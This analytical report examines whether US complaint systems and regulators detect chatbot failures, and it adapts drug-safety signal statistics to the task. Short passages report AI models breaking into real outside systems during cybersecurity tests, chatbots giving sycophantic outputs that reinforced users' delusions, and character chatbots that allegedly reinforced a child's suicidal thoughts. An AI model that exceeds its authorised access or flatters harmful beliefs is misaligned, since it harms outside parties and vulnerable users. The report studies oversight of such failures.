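In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as quoted by Santa Clara University. Only OpenAI could have made this estimate. Altman had recently put weekly users at 800 million, which would make about 560,000 people a week. That number includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT and people whose messages only looked worrying, so it does not measure how many people the chatbot harmed.

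The New York Times looked for individual cases and found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder. Reporters can find out what happened to a person after the chat, which OpenAI's estimate cannot show, but nobody knows how many cases they missed.

A topic's share of messages can also be a poor guide to how much it matters to users. OpenAI's economists classed only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages as being about companionship or social and emotional issues. Yet when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 406 (30 percent) of the 1,332 complaint posts that Dai, Garcia and colleagues identified on Reddit involved emotional ties. An analyst at OpenAI who looked only at message counts could easily have thought the issue minor.

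State authorities eventually recognised the pattern. During 2025, a coalition of attorneys general called on AI companies to deal with "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to the Illinois Attorney General. The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, almost 15 months after the Utah complaint, and eight more states followed in October. By then OpenAI had withdrawn one update, consulted mental health experts and published its estimate. The lawsuits may still force further changes, but they came too late to count as early detection of the delusions.

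### Character.AI: a lawsuit alerted the states

States learned of the problem with Character.AI from a bereaved family. The company's chatbots play characters, including celebrities, cartoon figures and supposed therapists. A 2024 wrongful-death lawsuit alleged that the chatbots had drawn a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. Illinois and several other states then began investigating. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), Massachusetts also began its investigation after the lawsuit.

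The company had the conversations, so it had the evidence before the family or the states did. It is unclear whether anyone there had recognised the danger, though a trial might have shown this. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the argument that free speech law protected the chatbot's output. The parties then settled, and the judge's order followed in January 2026. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reports that they did not announce any payment. Six days after the January order, a lawyer asked the FTC for its internal records on AI-related harm to children. As with ChatGPT, an outsider had to request records to find out what the agency knew.

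The states' investigation found possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Character.AI has since voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. A lawsuit, several investigations and a lot of bad publicity could each have contributed, and the Illinois Attorney General does not claim that the states caused the change.

On 14 October 2026, at least 21 months after the lawsuit, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy case. They called the restrictions incomplete and warned that a buyer could reverse them. They asked for protections in any sale and reserved the right to challenge a sale. The filing could make a temporary fix last, a useful role that neither users nor a failing company could easily fill, but it came too late to count as early detection.

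The states applied what they had learned to other companies. In 2025 the Illinois attorney general co-led a coalition that wrote to major AI companies, asking them to prevent sexually inappropriate conversations with children. If the letter led another developer to fix a chatbot, the states may have prevented harm before anyone had reason to complain, but nobody has documented such a case.

### Bank chatbots: a pattern found in complaints

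The clearest example of an agency recognising a pattern in its own complaints is the CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), which warned that banks' chatbots were trapping customers in "doom loops", repeating unhelpful answers without letting them reach a person. By then the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and about 98 million people had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022.

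The CFPB quoted eight complaints, the earliest from June 2020 and the latest from January 2023. One came from a credit card customer whose payment was due that day. The virtual assistant kept sending the customer in circles, so the customer expected a late fee. In another, a debt collector's chat feature kept telling someone who was disputing a debt to log in, although the person had no account.

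Roughly three years passed between the first of these complaints and the warning, but six of the eight date from 2022, and a single complaint in 2020 would not have justified a national warning. The banks and other companies had the first chance to notice, because customers were struggling with the companies' own software. The CFPB could see that people were having similar trouble at different companies, which no single bank could learn from its own customers.

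Nearly all of the quoted complaints concern failures that were obvious to the customer, such as a frozen window, an endless loop or having no human to talk to. The CFPB also warned that chatbots based on language models could give false information, but its evidence came from academic studies and press tests of ChatGPT and similar products. Most of the industry still used simpler chatbots with preset answers, so there may have been few such errors to report. Customers are also less likely to complain about a wrong answer that sounds right. Ruth would have had no reason to complain about her bank's assistant until her money was gone. Consumer groups could find such errors sooner by testing the chatbots.

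The CFPB stated that the report imposed no legal obligations, but it reminded banks that they could break existing law by using a faulty chatbot. It promised to keep monitoring the market and invited more complaints. It did not name any bank that had repaired its chatbot, before or after the warning. The report's endnotes link each quotation to an entry in the public complaint database, so a researcher could check whether anything had changed in the eight cases.

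### Break-ins during testing

In the most widely reported AI incidents of 2026, models undergoing cybersecurity tests entered real outside systems. Consumers had no part in these incidents. Anthropic disclosed four of them between July and September, and UK government testers reported another. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done similar things.

An organisation may have spotted an intruder before the tester did, so disclosure does not show who noticed first. But the organisation probably would not have known that the intruder was an AI model. It could have given IC3 an internet address and some technical details, but its report would have looked like any other hacking case. Only the people running the test knew which model they were testing and what they had told it to do.

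### How the cases score

The table shows whether consumer agencies and state attorneys general meet the three conditions for early detection. "Unproven" means a change may have resulted from the agency's work, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

| Case | First known warning | Possession: held before the company acted | Recognition: saw a pattern | Effect: caused a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
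| GPT-4o update | OpenAI's testers, before 24 April 2025 | Only complaints about similar behaviour before the update | No evidence | No; OpenAI withdrew it within about five days |
| Delusions and ChatGPT | Emails to OpenAI and a complaint to the FTC, both March 2025 | Yes, the FTC | States, during 2025; no evidence for the FTC | Unproven |
| Character.AI | A family's lawsuit, 2024 | Yes, the states, through the lawsuit | Yes, after the lawsuit | Unproven |
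| Bank chatbots | Customers, by June 2020 | Yes, the CFPB | Yes, by 2023 | Unproven |
| Break-ins during testing | Not established; developers and UK government testers disclosed them | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

No agency clearly meets all three conditions in any of these cases. The CFPB comes closest to the detection that complaint systems are meant to provide, because it found the pattern in reports from consumers. The states did more to press Character.AI, but they learned what to investigate from an earlier lawsuit.

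This sample is too small to estimate how often agencies detect AI failures. Even if the first four were a random selection and every "unproven" counted as a failure, no successes in four would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 53 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The selection was also not random, because these cases became public through news stories, lawsuits and official announcements. If an agency quietly persuaded a company to fix a chatbot, or a developer repaired a fault before anyone complained, the case would probably not be here. The sample also leaves out driver-assistance software, where regulators have much more experience of turning complaints into recalls.

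The cases can support two narrower conclusions, which hold whether or not the cases are typical. The delusion complaints show that an agency can have relevant reports before the press does and still show no sign of having connected them. The bank chatbot case shows that agency staff can find an AI-related pattern by reading complaints.

A fairer test would start with a developer's dated list of corrected faults, rather than with scandals, and search Consumer Sentinel for complaints about each fault from before it was corrected. The FTC would have to run the search itself or give a researcher access. It would also have to act soon, because it keeps reports for only five years and will start deleting complaints from ChatGPT's first full year in 2028.

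## What floods, distorts and silences complaint data

In 2023, CFPB staff warned of "doom loops" they had found in complaints about bank chatbots. The number of complaints staff have to search has since grown, from about 1.7 million received that year to 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. A rise like this could mean that companies are harming more people, that complaining has become easier, or that a few firms are filing in bulk. Unless an agency can tell which, it can't learn much from the rise.

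### What the totals count

Published totals for 2025 differ by almost two million because they count different things.

| Total for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 6.64 million | Everything the CFPB received |
| 5.98 million | Complaints it sent to companies |
| 5.42 million | Complaints that companies closed with an explanation or relief |
| 5.81 million | Credit reporting complaints it received |
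| 5.32 million | Credit reporting complaints it sent to companies |
| 4.8 million | Credit reporting complaints in an auditor's count |

Credit reporting made up 88 percent of the complaints the CFPB received. Most of these concerned Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three big credit bureaus, which keep records of people's debts and sell those records to lenders.

The last figure comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (Bracken, 2026) presents it as a count of all consumer complaints, up 4,200 percent since 2018, but GAO's summary gives that increase for consumer reporting alone. GAO also seems to have left out complaints that companies returned without a substantive answer. These were about 10 percent of the 5.32 million credit reporting complaints, which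 leaves 4.8 million.

The CFPB's totals exclude another 302,200 complaints that companies sent back as duplicates.

### Credit repair firms or real errors?

The CFPB blames the surge largely on misuse. Credit repair firms charge people to get damaging entries removed from their credit records, and the bureau accuses some of them of filing complaints while hiding their involvement. It also blames influencers who urge followers to complain, businesses that dispute accurate entries to raise credit scores, and AI tools that act for an individual. Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary of the CFPB's annual report, quotes the bureau's warning that AI lets bad actors submit "duplicative and spurious" complaints.

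Consumer groups point to real errors in credit reports. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) cites a 2012 FTC study that found verified errors in the reports of one in five consumers. For one in 20 consumers, the errors were serious enough to get them denied credit or charged more for it. Because errors affect tens of millions of people, even a small increase in the share who complain would produce a huge number of complaints.

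That explains why there could be so many genuine complaints, but not why they doubled in a year. The center itself notes that surveys in 2021 and 2024 found error rates similar to those in the 2012 study. If errors were about as common as before, something else must have changed, such as how easily people could complain or how many firms were filing complaints for them.

The center also argues that companies flagged only about 3 percent of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties. This figure predates the latest doubling, and it would miss baseless complaints that credit repair firms filed with their customers' permission. The 10 percent that companies returned in 2025 is also a poor measure of abuse, because a single credit bureau made most of the returns for suspected fraud.

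Complaint outcomes give each side some support. The three credit bureaus closed more than 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025, so many of the added complaints led to a change. But the 2024 figure is about 48 such closures per 100 credit reporting complaints, while the extra 3.1 million complaints in 2025 added only about 26 per 100. Either the added complaints were weaker on average or the bureaus examined them less carefully. The comparison is rough because companies used different definitions of relief.

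Complaints about everything other than credit reporting also rose, by about 70 percent, from a little under half a million in 2024 to roughly 830,000 in 2025. Credit repair firms may have filed some of these too, for example against debt collectors. In American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff*, Jim McCarthy, who designed the complaint database, gave other explanations for the earlier rise in 2024: scams on social media, news coverage of the CFPB's lawsuits and rules, and political and social issues.

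### How much of the surge comes from AI

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of AI writing in complaints. It analyses 687,241 complaint narratives, the consumers' own descriptions of what happened, which the CFPB used to publish. The method estimates the share of a large body of text that a language model wrote or substantially changed, without judging individual complaints. On complaints from before ChatGPT's release, it had a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent. The estimate rose to 15.3 percent by August 2023 and 17.7 percent by August 2024.

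AI-written complaints were more common in highly urbanised areas (18.2 percent) than elsewhere (10.9 percent). They were also slightly more common in areas where fewer people had degrees, so some people who used AI may otherwise have struggled to write a complaint. But these are averages for areas and don't show who wrote each complaint.

The estimate barely rose in the year to August 2024, while total complaints almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. If 17.7 percent of all complaints in 2024 were AI-assisted, that would be about 560,000 complaints. Even if none of them would have been filed without AI, they would account for little more than a third of that year's increase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not detect text written by newer models, so the true share could be higher. Their data also end before complaints doubled in 2025, when the CFPB's warnings about AI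 agents would matter most.

AI can also increase complaints without anyone acting in bad faith. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) starts from a simple model in which people file when the benefit they expect outweighs the burden of filing. AI reduces that burden by explaining the rules, writing the text and sparing people some of the strain of dealing with officials. Older technology has had similar effects. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 percent.

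Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries for services under strain from AI-assisted requests. They considered 2,288 services and kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable source blamed AI for a surge. Ten of these involved regulatory complaints. In almost all cases, people had a language model write the text and handled the rest themselves. They found no clear evidence of agents navigating government websites on their own, although officials would struggle to tell whether an agent had filled in a short form. They make no claim about how much of each surge AI caused, and some surges began before ChatGPT.

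People may also have a good reason to use AI to write complaints. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) describes research by Sang and Bae, who found in both observational data and experiments that complaints written with ChatGPT were more likely to win relief. The experiments matter because people who choose to use ChatGPT may differ in other ways from those who don't. If better writing wins relief, an analyst can't treat relief as proof that a complaint was more serious. In 176,942 complaints about bank accounts, Wang and colleagues found that the company's identity predicted relief much better than the type of problem did.

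### What the CFPB changed in 2026

In January the credit bureaus' trade association asked the CFPB to discourage premature and bulk complaints. On 4 February the CFPB added three pages of warnings to its online form. The agency told people to dispute an error with the credit bureau first and wait 45 days before complaining, and required them to confirm that they had. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, the warnings also appeared to people complaining about mortgages or debt collectors.

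The CFPB argues that the law on credit reporting requires people to use the credit bureaus' dispute process first. The National Consumer Law Center replies that the law creating the CFPB's complaint system contains no such condition. The dispute process can also be hard to use. In 2025 nearly 16,000 people complained of trouble making a dispute, or finding out about one, by phone. Records of earlier disputes are unreliable too. About 90 percent of consumers with relevant complaints said they had already disputed the error, but Equifax put the figure at 37 percent and TransUnion at about 30 percent.

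Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026) reports that the CFPB announced further changes on 24 June. Anyone creating an online account now had to verify an email address and a mobile phone number. Third parties had to disclose their involvement, and companies received new instructions on classifying their responses. The bureau also planned to check addresses and was considering letting companies return complaints from users who appeared to be abusing the process.

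The CFPB announced on 14 August that it would stop publishing complaint narratives, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026). The database continues because the law requires it. The CFPB argued that narratives are unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and that publishing them has little value and needlessly damages companies' reputations. The bureau still collects narratives and shares complaint information with other agencies, and it moved the old narratives to an online reading room.

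The CFPB is right that a narrative gives only one side of a story, but publishing complaints had some value. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that published complaints disciplined banks because depositors responded to them. The loss of the narratives is serious for detecting AI failures, because the database has no field for AI and outsiders had to search the narratives to find customers misled by a bank's AI assistant. Liang and colleagues also used the narratives for their estimate, which nobody outside government can now easily extend to complaints from late 2026.

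Before publishing its audit on 1 December, GAO asked the CFPB routine questions about how the bureau maintains and analyses complaint data. The bureau referred GAO to public information instead of answering. GAO then checked the data for gaps, obvious errors and consistency with published figures, and judged them reliable enough to describe trends since 2018 in the number and types of complaints sent to companies. The CFPB's general counsel replied that GAO was implying "a non-existent issue" with data quality, although the bureau itself had declared in June that the data were an unreliable guide to consumers' experiences.

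GAO's finding and the CFPB's warning in June can both be correct, because an agency can count six million complaints accurately without knowing how many are true. Bracken reports that GAO could not verify the CFPB's concerns about the submissions.

The new barriers had not reduced the number of complaints by the autumn. The CFPB sent companies almost 5.4 million complaints between January and September 2026, about as many as GAO counted for all of 2025. At that pace, the total would grow by about a third in 2026, after doubling in 2025. The warnings may have slowed the growth, or it may have been slowing anyway.

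Meanwhile, the bureau has fewer people to read complaints and acts on less of what they find. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* reports that the bureau's staff fell by almost 40 percent between January 2025 and July 2026, and the CFPB's proposal to cut its workforce by 67 percent is still in litigation. It closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations of companies and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It has started one enforcement case since adopting its new priorities, whereas it used to start between 8 and 56 a year. It also withdrew from joint enforcement with the states, so a state attorney general who finds a pattern in CFPB complaints would probably have to pursue it without the bureau.

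### When a language model sorts the complaints

An agency with too many complaints and too few staff might well use a language model to sort them. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded to the surge with AI tools of their own.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested whether wording alone can change an AI system's decision on a complaint. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote CFPB complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, education, incomes and locations. Three AI systems then decided whether each version deserved money, some other remedy or nothing.

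In the main test of 1,000 complaints, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time, depending on the system. Complaints in styles associated with older, better-educated and wealthier writers did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Changing the facts had at least 49 times the effect of the largest difference between styles.

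One AI checker flagged 3.3 percent of the rewritten versions as having changed an important fact, and another flagged 11.7 percent. The inconsistency remained when Priest excluded the flagged versions. Two of the three systems were small OpenAI models, well behind the best available in late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to newer systems.

Priest tested decisions about remedies, and sorting by topic may be easier. If a sorting system made random errors at a similar rate, they would hardly affect a count of 100,000 complaints, but they could matter a great deal when there are only a few. For example, three delusion complaints had reached the FTC by April 2025, and losing one would remove a third of the evidence.

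Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision had mixed results. It nearly eliminated one system's gaps by education and income, reversed two of another system's gaps, and made neither system's individual decisions more consistent. An agency could instead have staff read a random sample of the complaints the model had set aside, to see whether it was discarding a type that nobody had told it to look for.

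### People who never report

Agencies receive a flood of complaints, but far more fraud goes unreported. A US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey found that 14 percent of people who suffered personal financial fraud in 2017 reported it to the police. Keith Anderson, an economist who worked on the FTC's fraud surveys, found that 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaint service. The two studies define fraud differently and count reports to different organizations. A hundred reports would imply about 700 victims at the first rate and 2,100 at the second.

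Neither figure covers harm from chatbots, and people may report that harm even less often. Fraud victims usually discover eventually that their money has gone, as Ruth, the invented bank customer, did. If her bank's assistant had instead steered her into an account with a low interest rate, she might never have noticed. Others, such as rejected loan applicants, may not know that AI was involved.

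Shame probably keeps other people from reporting. Someone who sent money to a fake romantic partner has to describe the relationship to a stranger, and someone who believed a chatbot's delusional claims has to admit it. A useful report would also include the conversation, which can itself be embarrassing. In such cases, a relative may be the only person willing to report, as the mother in Utah was.

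Whether complaining does any good may also affect how many people complain. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reports that the share of servicemembers' complaints ending in relief fell from 35.4 percent in November 2024 to 7.4 percent a year later. A change in what people were complaining about could explain some of that fall. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB?* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the bureau's acting director ordered staff to stop work and 16,000 complaints reportedly piled up. Consumers still filed more than twice as many complaints in 2025 as in 2024.

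The trade-off between the effort of filing and the personal gain helps explain how complaints can surge while many people stay silent. Removing a debt from a credit record could get someone a cheaper mortgage, and an AI tool or a credit repair firm will do most of the filing, but a person who wants to warn others about a chatbot's medical advice gains nothing personally. When filing becomes easier, people with money at stake probably respond most, and the database fills with claims for relief while warnings remain rare.

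### Why more reports can mean less information

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 complaints one year, including 1,000 about wrong answers from AI assistants. The next year it receives 200,000 complaints, including 1,500 of this kind. The AI complaints have grown by half, but their share has fallen from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. A monitoring system that tracks shares, like the one tested on Reddit posts, would miss the increase. Staff who can read only 10,000 randomly chosen complaints a year would see about 100 AI complaints in the first year and about 75 in the second.

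Two hundred complaints about the same fault are strong evidence if they come from separate customers, but they are evidence of only one case if a single firm has sent 200 AI-reworded versions of one customer's story.

The CFPB can avoid some of this because it labels complaints by financial product. An analyst investigating bank chatbots can set aside the 5.8 million credit reporting complaints, so Ruth's complaint about her savings would not be lost among them. But the warnings, the identity checks and the shortage of staff to read her complaint would still affect her.

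### Filters and what they cost

Schmitz and colleagues found that governments can usually deal effectively with a surge in filings. The quickest way is to make filing harder, which puts off poorer people and those less comfortable with technology. The table compares the main options for a complaint system that must also detect AI failures.

| Measure | What it would remove | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
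| Verified phone and email | Many fake or automated accounts | Reports from people without their own mobile phone, or who want to stay anonymous |
| Limits per phone number or internet address | Bulk filing from one place | Reports from shared phones, libraries, shelters and legal aid offices |
| Removing duplicates | Repeated copies of one case | Genuine reports that happen to use similar words |
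| Registering bulk filers | Hidden filing by credit repair firms | Extra work for charities that help many people |
| Checking a random sample | Nothing; it estimates how many complaints are genuine | Staff time, and little help with rare harms |

The credit bureaus' trade association requested limits on complaints per internet address, but the CFPB did not include them in the changes it announced in June. The National Consumer Law Center notes that 22 percent of households, and 46 percent of those with very low incomes, have no home broadband. Under such limits, some of these people would have to file from a library or shelter that had already reached its limit. The center and National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* both point out that a limit per phone number could also stop an identity theft victim from complaining about each of the dozens of companies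 involved.

Identity checks are easier to justify when an agency has to send the complaint to a company, because the company needs to know whose account to examine. They matter less for a warning about a chatbot, where the conversation can be useful even if the sender is anonymous. Collecting more personal data also creates a security risk. Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures* reports that a federal watchdog found the CFPB had failed to fix serious security weaknesses promptly.

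Removing duplicate complaints does consumers the least harm if the agency matches the person, the account and the date of the incident. Matching the wording would be dangerous now that so many people write with the same few chatbots. Ten customers of the same bank could describe the same faulty answer in nearly identical words, and a filter might delete nine of their complaints as copies.

AI assistance could make complaints easier to analyse. *The Moving Frontier* (2026) describes Hear Me Out, an Australian platform from the National Justice Project that uses AI to help people find the right body and write a complaint. It also records structured information without names, so its operators can look for patterns across institutions. A six-month pilot in New South Wales helped with more than 400 complaints. A similar tool could collect information about AI products, which the CFPB's form does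 not.

Checking a random sample of complaints would do the most to settle the argument over the CFPB's data without making it harder for anyone to complain. If staff contacted 1,000 randomly chosen complainants and confirmed that 60 percent had a genuine problem, the true share would probably lie between 57 and 63 percent. Some people would not reply, and the agency would have to report them separately instead of assuming their complaints were false. The sample would probably miss a rare AI failure. If 500 of the 6.6 million complaints described one, a random 1,000 would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. Staff would have to search the complaint narratives for the failure first and then check a sample of the matches.

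## How separate reports become a warning

Suppose an agency's staff search its complaints and find 24 that describe the same fault in one chatbot. They still have to decide whether 24 is a lot. A popular chatbot attracts more complaints of every kind than an obscure one, and people are more likely to report a fault they have read about. Drug safety agencies have dealt with this problem for decades, because they too hear from an unknown fraction of the people harmed.

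Pooled reports can also persuade companies and lawmakers who would dismiss a single story. Rideshare drivers suspected they were underpaid, and a project called FairFare combined their pay information to measure by how much. Dai and colleagues credit its statistics with helping drivers organise and directly affecting legislation.

### The reporting ratio

The simplest statistical tool in drug safety is the proportional reporting ratio. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) applied it to Britain's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions. The analyst divides the share of reports about one product that concern a particular harm by the same share for all other products. The table gives an invented example with 2,000 complaints about chatbots.

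| | Told the user to stop taking medication | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 24 (a) | 376 (b) | 400 |
| All other chatbots | 32 (c) | 1,568 (d) | 1,600 |

The ratio is

(a ÷ (a + b)) ÷ (c ÷ (c + d)) = (24 ÷ 400) ÷ (32 ÷ 1,600) = 6% ÷ 2% = 3

Complaints about Chatbot A are three times as likely to involve advice to stop medication as complaints about its competitors are.

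A ratio of 3 could still be luck, so analysts also calculate a chi-squared value, which grows as the table departs further from what chance would produce. A value of 4 or more would arise by chance less than one time in 20. Under a common rule, which *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs* applies to a rare drug reaction, a signal needs a ratio of at least 2, a chi-squared value of at least 4 and at least three reports. With N for the total number of reports, the formula is

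N(|ad − bc| − N/2)² ÷ ((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

For Chatbot A this gives 17.4, well above the threshold. The European Medicines Agency uses the same ratio to screen its database of suspected side effects. A study in the agency's catalogue used a simpler rule, which requires at least three reports and a 95 percent confidence interval entirely above 1. Chatbot A would also meet that rule, since its interval runs from 1.8 to 5.0.

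The ratio is especially useful to a consumer agency because the agency can calculate it without knowing how many people use each chatbot. Some kinds of under-reporting also don't affect it. If Chatbot A's users were half as likely to complain about anything, the agency would have 12 medication complaints out of 200, and the share would still be 6 percent.

However, complaints about other problems can hide a signal. If Chatbot A's owner raised its price and 800 customers complained, the 24 medication complaints would make up 2 percent of 1,200 complaints. The ratio would fall to 1 and the signal would disappear, although just as many people had received dangerous advice. An analyst could exclude billing complaints, but would then have to decide which others to exclude. The ratio also stays near 1 if every chatbot has the same fault, which could easily happen when several companies build on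 one model.

The usual rule is a poor guide when there are only a few reports, such as the three early complaints to the FTC about ChatGPT and delusions. Suppose an analyst had compared 93 complaints about ChatGPT, including those three, with 107 about other AI companies, one of which also involved delusions. The share of complaints involving delusions would have been about 3.5 times as high for ChatGPT, but the chi-squared value would have been only 0.4, so the analyst would have found no signal. Someone who read the three complaints could still have noticed that they described similar behaviour. For grave harms, an agency should treat the statistics as a reason to look at more cases, but it should never ignore the cases it has because the statistics show no signal.

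An agency that compares dozens of products on dozens of harms will also find some high ratios by chance. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which examines antibiotics in Japan's side-effect database, supplements the usual rule with a correction for the number of comparisons.

### Checking after every report

An agency that checks its figures after every report needs a statistical test designed for repeated checking. The researchers who looked for trends in Reddit posts about ChatGPT needed one too. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test for reports of harm, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit. The test compares a group's share of reports with its share of usage. If a group accounts for 5 percent of usage but 30 percent of reports,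 either its members suffer more harm or they report it more readily.

The researchers mostly define groups by age, sex or race, but they note that a group could also be everyone who received the same batch of a medicine. For an AI product, a useful group would be the users of one model version, such as the one behind the assistant that misled Ruth, the invented bank customer.

The agency first chooses a factor, β (beta). The test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of usage.

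To get from reports to risk, the agency has to separate harm from readiness to report. Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per case of harm, including mistaken reports, divided by the average number. Multiplying them shows how over-represented the group will be:

share of reports ÷ share of usage = relative risk × relative reporting

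This follows from Bayes' rule. The left side equals the group's reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate, and a reporting rate is the rate of harm times reports per harm. For example, if users of one version suffer harm 1.5 times as often as average and file 1.2 times as many reports per harm, their share of reports is 1.8 times their share of usage.

Suppose the agency assumes that a group's relative reporting is at most b. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, its relative risk is at least β/b. In an example from Dai, Gradu and colleagues, a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, and the group over-reports by at most 25 percent. Its relative risk is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40 percent more often than average.

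The agency cannot learn b from the reports. If it sets β at 2 and people in the group are twice as likely as everyone else to report a problem when they have one, an alarm can go off even if the group's risk is average.

### A worked example

In the simplest form of the test, the agency counts the reports from each group and raises an alarm when a count reaches

t·β·μ + ½·√(2.07·t·ln(|G|·(2 + log₂t)²/α))

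The symbols mean:

- **t**: the number of reports received so far from all groups
- **β**: the over-representation the agency is willing to tolerate
- **μ**: the group's share of usage
- **|G|**: the number of groups the agency is testing
- **α**: the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm about any group
- **ln** and **log₂**: the natural logarithm and the logarithm to base 2

The part before the plus sign is the number of reports the group would file at exactly β times its share. The rest is a margin for chance variation, which grows when the agency tests more groups or wants fewer false alarms. The log₂ term accounts for the repeated checking. The ½ is the largest possible standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a report comes from the group. The 2.07 is a constant from the proof.

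Suppose banks' assistants run on 20 versions of a developer's model, and the version Ruth used handles 5 percent of conversations. The agency has received 200 reports of wrong fraud advice. It sets β at 2 and α at 0.05.

1. At twice its share, the version would account for 200 × 2 × 0.05 = 20 reports.
2. The base-2 logarithm of 200 is 7.64, and (2 + 7.64)² is about 93.
3. Multiplying 93 by 20 and dividing by 0.05 gives about 37,200, whose natural logarithm is 10.52.
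4. The margin is ½ × √(2.07 × 200 × 10.52), or about 33.

The exact total is slightly more than 53, so it takes 54 reports to trigger the alarm. If the version were no worse than the others and its users were no more willing to report, the agency would expect 10 reports.

The test is very cautious at first because the margin is large relative to the number of reports. The next table shows how the requirement changes as reports accumulate.

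| Reports so far | Expected from the version | Needed for an alarm | Needed share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 22 | 44% |
| 200 | 10 | 54 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 308 | 15% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 2,347 | 12% |

The agency cannot run the test without knowing the version's share of usage. If the share were 6 percent instead of 5, the alarm would require 58 reports, and 54 would not be enough. At 15 percent, it would require 94. The agency cannot work out the share from complaints. The developer could supply total usage for each version, although it may have to get some of the numbers from the banks. The agency would also need to know which version each report was about, and none of the three US complaint systems has a field for that.

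### Heart inflammation after vaccination

Health agencies do have usage figures for vaccines, so researchers can try the test on real reports. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of harm after vaccination. Patients can report voluntarily, while manufacturers and health professionals have a duty to report. Each report covers the vaccine, the suspected side effect and the patient's age and sex.

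A VAERS report doesn't prove that the vaccine caused the illness. Staff look for a side effect that appears unusually often after a particular vaccine, then investigate and notify the people concerned. Dai and colleagues cite many side effects found this way. VAERS is also useful when the first suspicion comes from elsewhere, as it did with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. In early 2021 doctors published case studies of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination, and later analyses of larger sets of cases found that the risk was concentrated in young men.

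Dai, Gradu and colleagues replayed the myocarditis reports in their original order to see when their method would have found this. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a 10 percent limit on false alarms and β set at 2, 2.5 or 3. They started at 2 because they assumed that no group filed mistaken reports at more than twice the average overall reporting rate.

The researchers compared three versions of the test. The wide-margin version uses the formula above. The narrow-margin version replaces the ½ with √(βμ(1 − βμ)), which would reduce the alarm level in Ruth's example from 54 reports to 40. This version's limit on false alarms is only approximate, so the researchers did not allow it to raise an alarm before the 25th report.

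In the betting version, the analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each new report coming from the group, at odds that would be fair if the group filed exactly β times its share. The method adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive. If the group is no more over-represented than that, the analyst can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $400 is at most 1 in 400. Over 20 groups, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 20 in 400, or 5 percent, so $400 would be the alarm level in Ruth's example.

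All three versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports (22 February to 20 April 2021), depending on the version and on β. They flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 to 612 reports (8 May to 6 June). Regulators did not authorise vaccination for ages 12 to 15 until May.

The original order of the reports probably helped the tests raise alarms sooner. With β at 2, the wide-margin test needed 69 reports in that order. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the wide-margin test raised an alarm within the first 100 reports in only about 20 of the shuffles, compared with about 80 for the betting test and all 100 for the narrow-margin test.

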